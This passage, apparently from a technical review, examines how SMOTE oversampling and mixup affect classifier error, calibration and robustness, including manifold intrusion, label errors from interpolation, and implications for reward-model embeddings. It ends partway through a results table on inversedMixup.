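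Points in this empty interior are closer to new data than real examples are. The average squared distance per feature from a new example is 2σ² to a real example and (1 + 2/3)σ² to a synthetic one. Blagus and Lusa simulated 80 samples with labels unrelated to the features, 44 in one class and 36 in the other, so balancing the classes took only eight synthetic points. With 300 features, the nearest neighbor of every test sample was a synthetic point.

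SMOTE's interpolated points badly hurt nearest-neighbor classifiers on real data. One breast cancer dataset had 22,283 gene measurements for each of 247 patients, 34 of whom had the rarer, estrogen-receptor-negative type of tumor. A classifier based on a vote of the five nearest patients recognized 26.5 percent of the rare tumors and 97.2 percent of the common ones. After SMOTE, it recognized 98.4 percent of the rare tumors but only 13.2 percent of the common ones. Its ROC-AUC fell from 0.77 to 0.67, so the ranking got worse too. Discarding common cases instead of using SMOTE raised the ROC-AUC to 0.86. When Blagus and Lusa first narrowed the data to 40 informative genes, SMOTE generally helped nearest-neighbor classifiers.

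SMOTE had little effect on most other classifiers in high dimension. Some of them rely mainly on the class means, which SMOTE preserves. The synthetic points are strongly correlated with their parents (0.61 if the parents are independent) and with other points from the same parents, so a thousand of them carry much less information than a thousand new examples. Blagus and Lusa warn that a statistical test on the enlarged data gives p-values that are too small, making uninformative features look significant.

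### SMOTE against plain copying

Copying rare examples at random keeps their variance and never puts a point in an empty region. *Classification Imbalance as Transfer Learning* (Xia and Klusowski, 2026) compares copying with SMOTE by excess risk, the gap between a model's average loss and the lowest achievable loss, on a population where both classes are equally common. Up to logarithmic factors, the upper bound for copying is the same as for a balanced sample with N₁ examples of each class, where N₁ is the number of rare examples in the data. The bound for SMOTE has an extra term of order N₁^(−1/d), where d is the number of features. With 1,000 rare examples, N₁^(−1/d) is 0.03 for two features, 0.50 for ten and 0.997 for 2,048.

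An upper bound on SMOTE's error cannot prove that SMOTE is worse, since the true error may be far below the bound. This bound also contains a term proportional to 5^d/√N₁, which exceeds any plausible loss at ten features. It also assumes that the loss changes smoothly with the input, which rules out decision trees. *Concentration and excess risk bounds for imbalanced classification with synthetic oversampling* (Ahmad, Mousavi Kalan and colleagues, 2025) starts from different assumptions, but Xia and Klusowski report that its bound has the same exponent, 1/d.

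Xia and Klusowski's simulations are more direct evidence. They trained logistic regression on two bell-shaped classes, with the rare class making up 10 percent of the data, and kept the distance between the class centers fixed as they added features. SMOTE had a higher excess risk than copying in virtually every simulation, and the gap grew with the number of features. The lost variance probably contributes, because it makes the rare class look more compact, and therefore easier to separate, than it is. This would push a model toward overly extreme predictions, which would also fit the low calibration slopes SMOTE produced in clinical simulations.

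On real tables with few features, copying scores only slightly higher than SMOTE. The difference in average PR-AUC was 0.004 across Sakho and colleagues' six datasets.

### Do synthetic points land among the other class?

A synthetic point meant for the rare class can also land among common examples. Hassanat, Tarawneh and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Oversampling for Class Imbalance Learning*, tested for this by hiding 10 percent of the common examples, oversampling the remaining data, and putting the hidden examples back. They found the real example closest to each synthetic point and counted an error if that example belonged to the common class, whether or not it had been hidden.

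The test covered more than 70 methods on three small datasets about yeast proteins, with 35 to 51 rare examples each. SMOTE's error rates were 37, 9 and 23 percent. Hiding more of the common examples raised the average error of the methods somewhat. The best method made almost no errors on the yeast data, but 64 percent of its points failed on a dataset of vehicle outlines.

Hassanat and colleagues conclude that synthetic points most likely belong to the common class, but their test can't establish this because they do not report how many real rare examples also have a common example as their nearest neighbor. Where classes overlap and common examples outnumber rare ones by about 30 to 1, that share could be high too. Methods that stay close to the originals also score better on the test, and exact copying would get a perfect score of zero. The test does show that many interpolated points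 fall in regions where the class is unclear, even in data with about ten features.

### What this suggests for embeddings

We can only infer how these results apply to reward models, because most of the evidence on SMOTE comes from tabular data with few features. The gene data, like embeddings, have far more features than examples, but gene measurements may be distributed very differently from text embeddings.

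Suppose a preference dataset contains 50 examples of a rare kind of answer, each with an embedding of 2,048 numbers. With K = 5, SMOTE's points lie on at most 250 lines, within a flat subspace of at most 49 dimensions, so they don't show how the data varies in the other 1,999 directions. The bell-shaped clouds that Sakho and colleagues propose would not fix this. For d-dimensional data, their method uses d + 1 neighbors by default so that each cloud can spread in every direction. Here each example would need 2,049 neighbors, but only 49 are available.

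Neighbors are closer together if the embeddings lie near a manifold of much lower dimension, because that dimension should then replace d in the distance formula. But with only 50 examples, (K/n)^(1/d) is still 0.63 on a five-dimensional manifold, the same as for 500 examples with ten features. Neighbors would probably be far enough apart for a straight line between them to leave a curved manifold.

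Developers can check where synthetic embeddings fall before training, without any labels. They can set aside some real embeddings of the rare kind and compare them with the synthetic ones on total variance and distance to the nearest training example. Much lower variance among the synthetic embeddings would reveal contraction, and distances close to zero would reveal copying.

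## When does mixing examples and labels improve calibration and robustness?

Mixup contracts the data much as SMOTE does, but it also averages the labels, which lowers a model's confidence between examples. Light mixing usually improves the calibration of an overconfident classifier, but heavy mixing tends to make it underconfident. The calibration benefit is greatest when a model has many parameters for its amount of training data, and it usually disappears if developers recalibrate the model on held-out examples. Mixup also makes image classifiers more accurate on corrupted images, even when the mixing is heavy.

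### How mixup restrains a model

Suppose a classifier is 99 percent sure that one photo shows a cat and that another shows a dog. On the line between the two photos, it may stay 99 percent sure of "cat" almost to the middle and then switch to "dog". Ordinary training has no examples on the line, so nothing discourages the jump. Mixup adds points along it, such as the midpoint, which is labeled half cat and half dog. At the midpoint, predicting 99 percent for either animal gives a loss of 2.31, compared with 0.69 for predicting 50 percent each. The loss on such mixtures is lowest when the predicted probabilities change in proportion to the mixing weight.

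Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?*, rewrote this effect as a penalty added to the ordinary loss. They start from an equivalent description of mixup. With cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, training on mixed labels has the same average loss as moving each example x_i part of the way toward a random example x_j and keeping the label y_i. The average fraction of the way that x_i moves, a, equals the share of variance that mixup removes, α/(2α + 1). Expanding the loss to second order gives, for two classes,

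L_mix ≈ L + a · mean[(p_i − y_i) ∇f(x_i)·(x̄ − x_i)]

+ (a/4) · mean[p_i(1 − p_i) (∇f(x_i)·(x_j − x_i))²]

+ (a/4) · mean[(p_i − y_i) (x_j − x_i)ᵀ ∇²f(x_i) (x_j − x_i)].

L is the ordinary loss, f(x) is the model's log odds for class 1, p_i is the probability it gives for x_i, and x̄ is the average input. The gradient ∇f measures how fast the log odds change as the input changes, and ∇²f measures how much they curve.

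The first added term is large when the model makes errors on examples and its log odds drop steeply toward the center of the data. The second penalizes steep changes in the direction of other examples, most strongly where the model is undecided. The third depends on curvature and can have either sign, but it is zero for piecewise linear networks, such as those with ReLU activations. The coefficient a is less than half as large at α = 0.2 as at α = 1, so light mixing applies a much weaker penalty. On a toy dataset of two interlocking half-moons, this approximation stayed close to the true mixup loss for logistic regression and a small network.

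### Light mixing and heavy mixing

Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019) made the first careful measurements of mixup's effect on calibration in *On Mixup Training*. They trained an 18-layer image network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photos with 10 and 100 classes. On CIFAR-10, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 2.3 percent without mixup, 1.9 percent at α = 0.4 and 10 percent at α = 1. On CIFAR-100, it was 4.9 percent without mixup, 3.5 percent at α = 0.5 and 9.1 percent at α = 1. Mixup raised accuracy by about one percentage point in all four cases, so a developer who measured only accuracy would have missed the worse calibration at α = 1.

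Heavy mixing makes a network underconfident because the mixed labels put less weight on any one class. At α = 0.2, the parent with the larger share contributes 90 percent of a mixture on average, and at α = 1 it contributes 75 percent. With ten equally common classes, the average label for that parent's class is 0.91 or 0.78 (slightly more than the share, because the other parent sometimes belongs to the same class). A network that is right 96 percent of the time would be underconfident by 5 or 18 percentage points if it had the same confidence on real photos. The real effect is usually smaller, since the network can still be more confident on real photos than on the mixtures between them.

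Later experiments confirm the pattern but differ on which values of α are safe. Hu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, measured an ECE on CIFAR-10 of 3.3 percent without mixup, 2.5 percent at α = 0.2, and 11.4 percent at α = 0.4, the setting that had worked for Thulasidasan and colleagues. They trained each model only once, so small differences between their figures mean little, but the increase at α = 0.4 is large.

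The right amount of mixing also depends on how overconfident the model is without it. In *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained an 18-layer network on Tiny-ImageNet, a hard dataset, and mixup at α = 0.5 reduced its ECE from 23.2 to 4.0 percent. On photos of house numbers, where the network was only slightly overconfident, the same setting raised the ECE from 2.2 to 11.2 percent. *On Calibration of Mixup Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) had already reported that mixup can degrade calibration, and Wang and colleagues attribute the contradictory findings to different choices of α.

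The improvement comes more from mixing the labels than from the extra inputs. Thulasidasan and colleagues also tried mixing images while giving each mixture the full label of its nearer parent, and this did not improve calibration. SMOTE also gives its points full labels, so we should not expect it to reduce overconfidence as mixup does.

### Mixing hidden layers

A reward model's scoring head receives embeddings, so the most relevant variant of mixup is manifold mixup, which averages the vectors inside a network instead of its inputs. Thulasidasan and colleagues compared manifold mixup with input mixup on networks with 18 and 34 layers.

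| ECE | Inputs mixed, 200 epochs | Hidden layers mixed, 200 epochs | Hidden layers mixed, 2,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 18 layers | 2.0% | 4.7% | 7.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 34 layers | 4.0% | 4.0% | 0.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 18 layers | 4.7% | 22.0% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 34 layers | 3.0% | 18.7% | 3.0% |

With equal training time, mixing hidden layers was never better and was much worse on CIFAR-100. Part of the reason may be that those networks were undertrained, since the 18-layer one went from 74.8 percent accuracy after 200 epochs to 79.7 percent after 2,000. Longer training removed most of this disadvantage on CIFAR-100 but made calibration worse in one of the CIFAR-10 networks. Hu and colleagues also found mixed results. At α = 0.4, mixing hidden layers gave a higher ECE than mixing inputs on CIFAR-10 (13.9 against 11.4 percent) but a lower one on CIFAR-100 (8.0 against 12.6 percent).

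Results on text are more encouraging but older. Thulasidasan and colleagues mixed word embeddings in a small text classifier, and calibration improved on all three datasets, which covered movie reviews and types of questions. *Mitigating Strong-Modality Collapse in Multimodal Learning via Inverted Asymmetric Fusion* (2026) describes a model that combines feature vectors from three kinds of input and mixes them to discourage overconfidence. It uses α = 0.05, so the smaller share in each mix averages only about 3 percent.

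In manifold mixup, the layers below the mixing point keep learning, so the network can rearrange its internal vectors until the mixed labels are reasonable for the points between them. If the language model is frozen, its embeddings can't move, so a head trained on them has to fit whatever labels mixup assigns to the points between them.

Mixup may have no effect on the simplest such head, a linear one that predicts a numerical target and is trained with squared error. Its error on a mixture is the weighted average of its errors on the two parents, so if the head has an intercept, the best fit is the same with or without mixup. Zhang, Deng and colleagues derive a penalty on the variance of the outputs for hidden-layer mixing with squared error, but the form of the penalty suggests that they rescale the mixtures, which plain mixup does not do. Mixup can affect a head that has nonlinear layers,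 or one whose scores pass through a logistic function, as in the Bradley-Terry loss.

### Why the gain depends on dimension and sample size

In *When and How Mixup Improves Calibration*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2022) prove a theorem about when lower confidence is an improvement. They study two equally common classes with spherical Gaussian distributions in p dimensions, centered at θ* and −θ*, with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. With labels y of 1 and −1, the classifier estimates θ* by averaging y_i x_i over n training examples, then uses the estimate θ̂ to compute the log odds that a new point x has label 1 as 2θ̂·x/σ².

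The estimate is too long when there are many dimensions. Each coordinate of θ̂ has a sampling error with variance σ²/n, and the errors add up over p coordinates, so the squared length of θ̂ is about ‖θ*‖² + σ²p/n. The noise makes the classifier's log odds too extreme. To be right on average, they would have to be multiplied by

c = ‖θ*‖² / (‖θ*‖² + σ²p/n).

Mixup also multiplies the estimate θ̂ by a constant. Averaging the products of the mixed inputs and mixed labels gives [λ² + (1 − λ)²]θ̂, plus a term that vanishes when the classes are balanced. If λ is uniform between 0 and 1, the bracketed factor averages 2/3, which is also the fraction of the variance that remains after interpolation.

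The table uses 1,000 training examples and ‖θ*‖ = σ = 1, so c = 1/(1 + p/n). It shows results for a new point to which the ordinary classifier assigns a probability of 95 percent.

| Dimensions (p) | p/n | Ordinary classifier | Mixup, uniform λ | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 95% | 88% | 95% |
| 500 | 0.5 | 95% | 88% | 88% |
| 2,000 | 2 | 95% | 88% | 73% |

With 500 dimensions, mixup happens to shrink the log odds by exactly the right amount. With 2,000, it removes only part of the overconfidence. With 10, the model is barely overconfident without mixup, so mixup introduces a calibration error.

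In the general theorems, some choice of mixing weights lowers the ECE with high probability when p/n lies in a certain range bounded away from zero. If p/n is close enough to zero, any fixed amount of mixing raises the ECE once n is large. If the classes are far enough apart, a small initial amount of mixing lowers the ECE more when p/n is larger. Another theorem extends the benefit to new data whose class centers have shifted, as long as the shift is not too large.

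Experiments with neural networks show the same trend. Zhang, Deng and colleagues trained fully connected networks on CIFAR images at α = 1, with between 10 and 3,000 units per layer. Mixup lowered the ECE of the larger networks and sometimes raised that of small ones. But the theorem guarantees only that some choice of mixing weights helps, so other choices can still harm calibration when p/n is high. The 18-layer network of Thulasidasan and colleagues has far more parameters than CIFAR-10 has images, and α = 1 still made it badly underconfident.

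By analogy, a linear scoring head on 2,048-dimensional embeddings has a p/n (dimensions divided by training examples) of about 2 with 1,000 comparisons and 0.02 with 100,000, so mixup would be more useful for the smaller dataset. This is an extrapolation, because real embeddings are not spread equally in all directions and comparisons are not class labels.

### Recalibrating the model afterwards

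In the two-cloud model, multiplying the log odds by 2/3 leaves every decision unchanged. Developers can do the same without synthetic examples by using temperature scaling, which divides a trained model's outputs by a constant T before converting them into probabilities. Uniform mixing corresponds to T = 1.5 here. Developers choose T on held-out data, so it depends on how overconfident the model is, whereas the factor in mixup follows from α.

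Wang and colleagues compared networks trained with and without mixup, before and after temperature scaling. They used four network sizes, four image datasets and three values of mixup's α parameter. Before scaling, the mixup networks had lower expected calibration error (ECE) in nearly 60 percent of comparisons. After temperature scaling was applied to both, the mixup networks had higher ECE in about 82 percent.

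For the 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 3.33 to 0.65 percent without mixup, and from 2.57 to 1.04 percent with mixup at α = 0.1. The differences between training with and without mixup are mostly well under one percentage point after scaling, much smaller than before. On CIFAR-100, however, mixup at α = 0.1 remained better after scaling for all four networks. *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration* (2023) also notes that temperature scaling can change how methods rank on calibration.

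Wang and colleagues traced the problem to the softened labels. Mixing only the labels, with real images as inputs, generally made the scaled ECE worse. Mixing images within the same class and keeping the full label gave a lower scaled ECE than ordinary training on three of the four datasets. This variant is close to SMOTE, but it mixes each image with a random member of its class instead of a neighbor. It lost the accuracy gain that is the usual reason to use mixup, and on Tiny-ImageNet its average accuracy was 3.7 points below that of ordinary training. So the softened labels reduce overconfidence when the model isn't recalibrated, but they seem to remove information that recalibration could have used.

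Wang and colleagues keep both advantages by mixing each pair of images twice with different weights and solving two linear equations to recover an output for each original image. They compare these outputs with the original labels. The best version improved average accuracy on all four datasets, by 0.4 to 3.4 points, and average ECE after scaling was slightly lower than with ordinary training.

*Beyond One-Hot Labels* (2025) explains disappointing results differently. It argues that images made by blending pixels look so unlike real ones that what a network learns from them about confidence transfers poorly. It proposes mixing the meaning of two images while keeping the objects whole. If that explanation is right, how closely synthetic examples resemble real data matters as well as how soft their labels are.

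### When another model labels the mixtures

In mixup, the labels for mixed examples can come from another model's predictions instead of the mixing weight. In distillation, a small student network learns to reproduce the probabilities of a larger teacher. In *Beyond Dark Knowledge*, Medina, Honeine and colleagues (2026) trained students on mixed images, using the teacher's predictions on those images as the targets. The teachers had trained only on real images.

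The teachers' predictions were far from linear between examples. Medina and colleagues compared each teacher's prediction for a mixture with the weighted average of its predictions for the two original examples. The gap was largest for mixtures halfway between the two examples, and the worst-calibrated of the four teachers had the largest gap. The students still became more linear than their teachers, which supports the idea that training on mixtures smooths a network even when its targets are not smooth.

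On CIFAR-100, the ordinary student had an ECE of 14.2 percent. Distillation from the strongest teacher gave 4.0 percent without mixup and 2.0 percent with it, so the teacher accounts for most of the improvement. With the weakest teacher, adding mixup raised the ECE from 3.1 to 3.6 percent. The gap between teachers was wider on ImageNet, a much larger dataset. There, students of the three stronger teachers had ECEs of about 4 percent, the ordinary student 12.7 percent, and students of the weakest teacher 19.4 percent. The ImageNet figures do not separate the effect of mixup from that of the teacher, but they do show that a poor source of labels can undo the benefit.

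### Robustness

The expansion of the mixup loss also connects it to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input chosen to raise the loss. Zhang, Deng and colleagues prove that if a model makes no errors on its training examples, its approximate mixup loss is at least as high as an approximation of its worst loss under attacks up to a certain size. Lowering the mixup loss therefore lowers an approximate upper bound on the loss under such attacks.

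The guaranteed size can be small. It equals the length of the shortest input times a times R, where R is the smallest absolute cosine between any training input and the model's gradient there. In a small network trained on 100 artificial points, R was 0.061, so at α = 1 the guarantee covers changes of about 2 percent of the shortest input's length. In the paper's test on photos of house numbers, mixup made a network much more accurate under a one-step attack. The paper leaves open whether mixup can help against attacks that take many steps.

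Hu and colleagues tested robustness to random damage using CIFAR-10 photos with 15 kinds of corruption, including noise and blur. Unlike adversarial changes, this damage isn't chosen to fool the model.

| Training | α | ECE, clean photos | Accuracy, corrupted photos | ECE, corrupted photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 3.3% | 75.5% | 17.6% |
| Inputs mixed | 0.2 | 2.5% | 77.0% | 10.1% |
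| Inputs mixed | 1.0 | 14.7% | 79.2% | 12.6% |
| Hidden layers mixed | 0.4 | 13.9% | 78.0% | 11.5% |
| Hidden layers mixed | 2.0 | 17.4% | 78.7% | 15.1% |

Every version of mixup improved both accuracy and calibration on the corrupted photos, including versions that ruined calibration on clean ones. The ordinary network stayed confident as its accuracy fell, so mixup's lower confidence was a better match for accuracy on the corrupted photos. Hu and colleagues describe a trade-off, because the heavier mixing that gives the best accuracy on corrupted photos also gives a high ECE. NoisyMix, a related method that adds noise to the mixtures, avoided this trade-off at α = 0.2. It was about 91.5 percent accurate on corrupted photos at both α = 0.2 and α = 1, but its ECE there was 4.2 percent at α = 0.2 and 21.2 percent at α = 1. Adding an explicit penalty on the gradient of the loss to ordinary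 mixup at α = 1 also cut the ECE on clean photos from 14.7 to 6.0 percent, without reducing accuracy on corrupted ones.

Mixup has its clearest advantage over temperature scaling on inputs far from the training data. Thulasidasan and colleagues trained a network on ten classes of photos and tested how well its confidence separated familiar photos from unfamiliar classes and from random noise. For unfamiliar classes, the ROC-AUC was 0.81 with ordinary training, 0.83 with mixup and 0.56 with temperature scaling. For noise, the figures were 0.73, 0.96 and 0.54. Temperature scaling lowered confidence on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, whereas mixup lowered it mainly on inputs unlike the training data. The test covered only one network and one training set, and noise is easier to recognize than a plausible but wrong input.

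## When does an interpolated label become label noise?

Mixup labels each mixture by the shares of its two parents, without checking whether that label is correct. The label is wrong if a real input could lie at the mixed point and would deserve a different one. If no real input could lie there, the label is neither right nor wrong. Large errors are most likely when the mixture falls among examples of a third class, or when the parents are far apart and the true label does not change steadily between them. Networks tend to learn the correct part of mixed labels before the errors, so mixup can help early in training and hurt later.

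### Manifold intrusion

If you lay a handwritten 1 over a handwritten 5, each at half strength, the result can look like an 8. Mixup labels it half 1 and half 5, even though the training set contains real 8s that look much the same. Guo, Mao and Zhang (2018), in *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization*, named this problem manifold intrusion, which occurs when a mixture matches or nearly matches a real example that has a different label.

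Guo and colleagues assume that every point on the data manifold has exactly one correct class and that points off the manifold have none. If a mixture of examples from classes A and B lands on the manifold, it therefore has a single true class, which contradicts the split label mixup gives it. No model can fit both the real data and these mislabeled mixtures, so the model underfits. Mixtures that stay off the manifold don't cause this conflict and only narrow the choice among models that already fit the real data, as a regularizer should. When Guo and colleagues trained on a fifth of the CIFAR-100 photos, a badly chosen mixing parameter α made mixup worse than ordinary training.

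Abhishek, Brown and Hamarneh (2022), in *Multi-Sample ζ-mixup*, show mixed digits that look like an 8 but have no 8 in their labels. They argue that a model should behave linearly only near real examples. Their method averages many examples but gives one of them more than half the weight. At the better of two settings, it had an error rate of 4.4 percent on CIFAR-10, compared with 4.7 percent for mixup and 5.5 percent for ordinary training. Mixup achieved most of the improvement without this precaution, so training can tolerate some badly labeled mixtures.

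### A lower bound on wrong labels

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Over-Training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization*, derived a lower bound on how often mixup's labels are wrong. Let f_j(x) be the true probability that an input x belongs to class j, and let x̃ = λx + (1 − λ)x′ be a mixture. Draw one label for x̃ from the true probabilities and another from mixup's label. The chance that the two differ is at least

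½ · Σ_j |f_j(x̃) − [λf_j(x) + (1 − λ)f_j(x′)]|.

This is the total variation distance between the two distributions. The table gives its value for equal mixtures of two examples.

| Classes of the parents | Truth at the midpoint | Mixup's label | Minimum chance of a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A or B, equally likely | half A, half B | 0% |
| A and B | A | half A, half B | 50% |
| A and B | C | half A, half B | 100% |
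| A and A | A | A | 0% |
| A and A | C | A | 100% |

The last row also covers SMOTE's errors, such as the points under the surface of the crushed can.

The bound is zero for every mixture only if the true probabilities change linearly between all pairs of inputs. Classes with sharp boundaries don't meet this condition. Suppose the true class switches from A to B halfway between two examples. A class sampled from mixup's soft label is then wrong with probability equal to the smaller mixing weight, which averages 25 percent at α = 1 and 10 percent at α = 0.2.

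Liu and colleagues state their theorem for the most probable class under each distribution, but their proof only works for labels drawn at random. Their formula also swaps λ and 1 − λ. In the example with the switch halfway, mixup's most probable class is correct for every mixture, even though a quarter of random draws are wrong at α = 1. So the noise in the bound includes some of the label softening that makes an overconfident network less confident. The error is more serious when the most probable class is wrong, because the mixture then pushes the network toward a wrong answer.

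### When the target is a number

Liu and colleagues also treat regression, where a model predicts a number instead of a class. Suppose the true function f is strongly convex with parameter ρ, which means that it curves upward everywhere at least as fast as the parabola (ρ/2)x². Mixup's label for a mixture of x and x′ is then too high by at least

(ρ/2) · λ(1 − λ) · ‖x − x′‖².

For example, f(x) = x² has ρ = 2. An equal mixture of 0 and 4 is 2, and its true value is f(2) = 4. Mixup averages the parents' values, 0 and 16, and assigns 8. This label is too high by 4, which matches the formula (1 × 0.25 × 16 = 4).

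The error grows with the square of the distance between the parents, so halving that distance cuts the error to a quarter. Mixing only close neighbors would remove most of the error, but a small set of high-dimensional embeddings may not contain close neighbors. Lighter mixing helps less, because lowering α from 1 to 0.2 reduces the average of the factor λ(1 − λ) from 0.167 to 0.071, which still leaves 43 percent of the error.

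Adding more mixtures does not average out the errors, because they all have the same sign. If the function curves downward, the labels are all too low. Suppose people rate very short and very long answers 2 out of 10 and medium-length answers 8. If length changes steadily along the line between two embeddings, mixing a very short answer with a very long one gives a point that looks like a medium-length answer but is labeled 2. A model trained on many such mixtures would underrate the best answers.

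### Why the errors appear late in training

To explain how these errors affect training, Liu and colleagues analyze a model with fixed features and trainable weights θ. Let θ* be the weights that the model would reach if every mixture had its correct label, and θ_noise the shift that mixup's errors cause. With squared error and small steps, each independent direction in the space of weights follows

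θ_t − θ* = (θ_0 − θ*)e^(−ημt) + θ_noise(1 − e^(−ημt)).

Here t is the training time, η is the learning rate, and μ measures how strongly the features vary in that direction. The error due to the starting weights shrinks with time, while the effect of the label errors grows from zero.

Suppose the correct weights are (1, 0), training starts at (0, 0), and the label errors would eventually bring the weights to (1, 0.5). If μ is ten times larger in the first direction than in the second, the squared distance to the correct weights falls from 1 to about 0.02 and then rises to 0.25. Stopping at the minimum would avoid almost all of the final error. If μ is the same in both directions, the squared distance falls only to 0.20 before rising to 0.25, so stopping early helps little.

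Label errors can shift the weights furthest in directions where the features vary little. The model learns those directions slowly, so the damage tends to come late in training. Liu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the test error that falls and then rises as training continues. The test error itself may not follow the same U shape, so they also ran experiments.

An 18-layer network was trained on CIFAR-10 for up to 1,600 epochs, or passes through the data, without the usual random cropping and flipping of photos. With mixup, test error fell for about 200 epochs and then kept rising. Ordinary training did not show this rise, though mixup still beat it for the first 400 epochs. With less training data, the rise started earlier. A 34-layer network on CIFAR-100 also got worse with long mixup training. On photos of house numbers, however, ordinary training on the full dataset got worse too,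 so mixup was not the only cause there.

Cropping and flipping delayed the decline considerably, even when Liu and colleagues used only a tenth of the CIFAR-10 photos. They suggest these transformations act like extra clean data. Since most image training includes them, the decline may rarely appear in practice. This reasoning doesn't extend to embeddings, because a list of numbers has no obvious equivalent of a flipped photo.

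Other experiments support label noise as the explanation. When Liu and colleagues turned mixup off at a suitable point and continued with only real examples, accuracy did not decline. They lost some of mixup's benefit if they turned it off too early, and the damage remained if they turned it off too late. In a small regression task, test error began rising sooner when λ was always 0.5, where the labeling error is largest, than when λ varied uniformly. This evidence is still indirect for photos because it does not establish how many CIFAR mixtures had wrong labels.

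During long training with mixup, accuracy fell on two newly collected sets of similar photos but kept rising on photos with heavy random noise. A developer who wants tolerance to damaged inputs might therefore train for longer than one who cares only about ordinary inputs.

Mixing also passes on any annotation errors in the original labels. Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Understanding Data Augmentation under Label Noise*, prove that augmentation loosens the guarantees on a model's performance whether or not the original labels are noisy, though looser guarantees do not necessarily mean a worse model.

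### Excluding or relabeling the intruders

For tabular data, the class of the nearest real example gives a rough test for intrusion. In *GenLabel*, Sohn, Shang and colleagues (2022) counted a mixture as intruding if that class differed from the classes of both parents. They compared ordinary mixup with a version that left out intruding mixtures, on 38 datasets with more than two classes and at most 20 features. Leaving them out raised accuracy by more than one percentage point on 24 datasets and made a difference of no more than one point on the other 14.

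Sohn and colleagues also propose a way to keep the intruding mixtures by giving them new labels. Their method, GenLabel, estimates how densely each class occupies the feature space. If p_c(x̃) is the estimated density of class c at the mixture, the new label gives class c the probability

p_c(x̃) / Σ_k p_k(x̃),

where the sum runs over all classes. If the classes are equally common and the densities are right, this is the true probability of class c. A mixture of a 1 and a 5 that lands among the 8s would get a label close to a full 8.

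The new labels differ from mixup's even when no third class is involved. For example, if two bell-shaped classes are centered at 0 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.25, a point at 0.6 has an 83 percent probability of belonging to the second class, and a point at 0.75 has a 98 percent probability. If the two parents lie at the centers, mixup assigns these points labels of 60 and 75 percent.

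Sohn and colleagues tested GenLabel with logistic regression on 109 datasets, chosen because the density estimates fit them well. It was more than half a percentage point more accurate than mixup on 60 percent of the datasets and more than half a point less accurate on 23 percent. Compared with ordinary training, it was better on 38 percent and worse on 31 percent. So relabeling often recovered accuracy lost to mixup, but ordinary training worked nearly as well on these small tabular datasets.

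GenLabel would be harder to use on embeddings. Sohn and colleagues describe a version that estimates densities from a network's hidden features, but estimating a density over 2,048 coordinates takes far more data, or much stronger assumptions, than over 20.

Another remedy is to avoid mixing distant examples. *Local Mixup*, the method in *Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality* (2022), restricts or downweights mixtures according to how far apart the parents are. *Mixup Regularization* (2025) notes that intrusion can also occur when mixing learned features, because the network may arrange them badly, and that the same local approach works there.

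*Intra-Cluster Mixup* (2025) mixes only examples from the same cluster. Its task is unusual because each label names a class that the example does *not* belong to. Suppose a photo of a cat is labeled "not a dog" and a photo of a dog is labeled "not a cat". Mixing them produces an image that shows both animals, with a label that partly rules out each. Removing this kind of noise from ordinary mixup improved accuracy by 7 percent.

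### What a label means in empty space

Mixed embeddings may seldom land in a third class. In *Embedding Space Interpolation Beyond Mini-Batch, Beyond Pairs and Beyond Examples*, Venkataramanan, Kijak and colleagues (2023) measured the squared distance from each mixed embedding to the nearest real one outside its parents' classes. For an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, the average was between 0.45 and 0.47 for all five mixup methods they compared. They suggest that real data fill only a tiny part of the embedding space, and that most mixtures therefore fall in the empty space between classes.

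This explanation is plausible in a space with about a thousand dimensions, but the distances don't establish it. The search for the nearest real embedding covered only the current batch of 128 photos, about one per class, so it could easily have missed a closer one. The figure of 0.46 also has to be compared with the distances between test photos of the same class, which Venkataramanan and colleagues report were 0.92 to 2.04 on average for three of the five methods. If the scales are comparable, a mixture was closer to some photo of a third class than two photos of one class typically were to each other. Even that would not prove intrusion, because interpolation pulls points toward the middle of the data, where they are closer to everything.

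If no real data lies between the classes, the true label there is undefined in Guo and colleagues' framework, and any function that is right on the data manifold is a perfect classifier, whatever it predicts elsewhere. The label "half cat, half dog" therefore can't be false for a point in that space. Training on it changes what the network predicts between cats and dogs, which matters only because it also changes the predictions for real photos nearby.

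The label can still become false if policy optimization later produces answers in that region. One can check whether any text could fall there by searching for a text whose embedding matches a given mixed embedding.

### Turning mixed embeddings back into sentences

Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *inversedMixup*, built a system that averages the embeddings of two labeled sentences and writes a sentence for the mixed embedding. BERT, an older language model, produces the embeddings, and LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, a larger model, writes the text. A small network called an adaptor converts BERT's embeddings into a form that LLaMA accepts as input. Kong and colleagues first trained the adaptor on unlabeled text so that LLaMA could reconstruct a sentence from its embedding, and then refined the adaptor on text from the task.

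Kong and colleagues mixed questions from several datasets, including TREC, which sorts questions into six types by the answer they call for. They gave equal weight to "What is the Milky Way?", which calls for a description, and "What year was Mercury discovered?", which calls for a number. LLaMA generated "What is the name of this planet?", which calls for the name of a thing. Mixup's label would have been half description and half number. In another mix, a question about a state's motto had a weight of 90 percent and a question about Elvis Presley's age had 10 percent. The result asked for the motto of the US Air Force, which they classed as a description, although the original questions called for a place and a number.

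To see how common such cases are, Kong and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether mixup's label suited each of 100 generated TREC sentences. Unsuitable labels became less common as one parent's share increased. When a label was unsuitable, GPT-4o chose a type for the sentence, which could match one of the parents or neither. A sentence whose type matches a parent is closer to the softened labels discussed above than to a collision with a third class. Most questions call for only one type of answer, so a judge will often reject a half-and-half label even when one half is correct. Sentences of a third type, like the one about the planet, are stronger evidence of intrusion.

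The table compares the accuracy, averaged over ten runs, of BERT classifiers trained without synthetic data, with plain mixup of sentence embeddings, and with inversedMixup.

| Dataset and training examples | No synthetic data | Plain mixup | inversedMixup |
|---|---|---|---|
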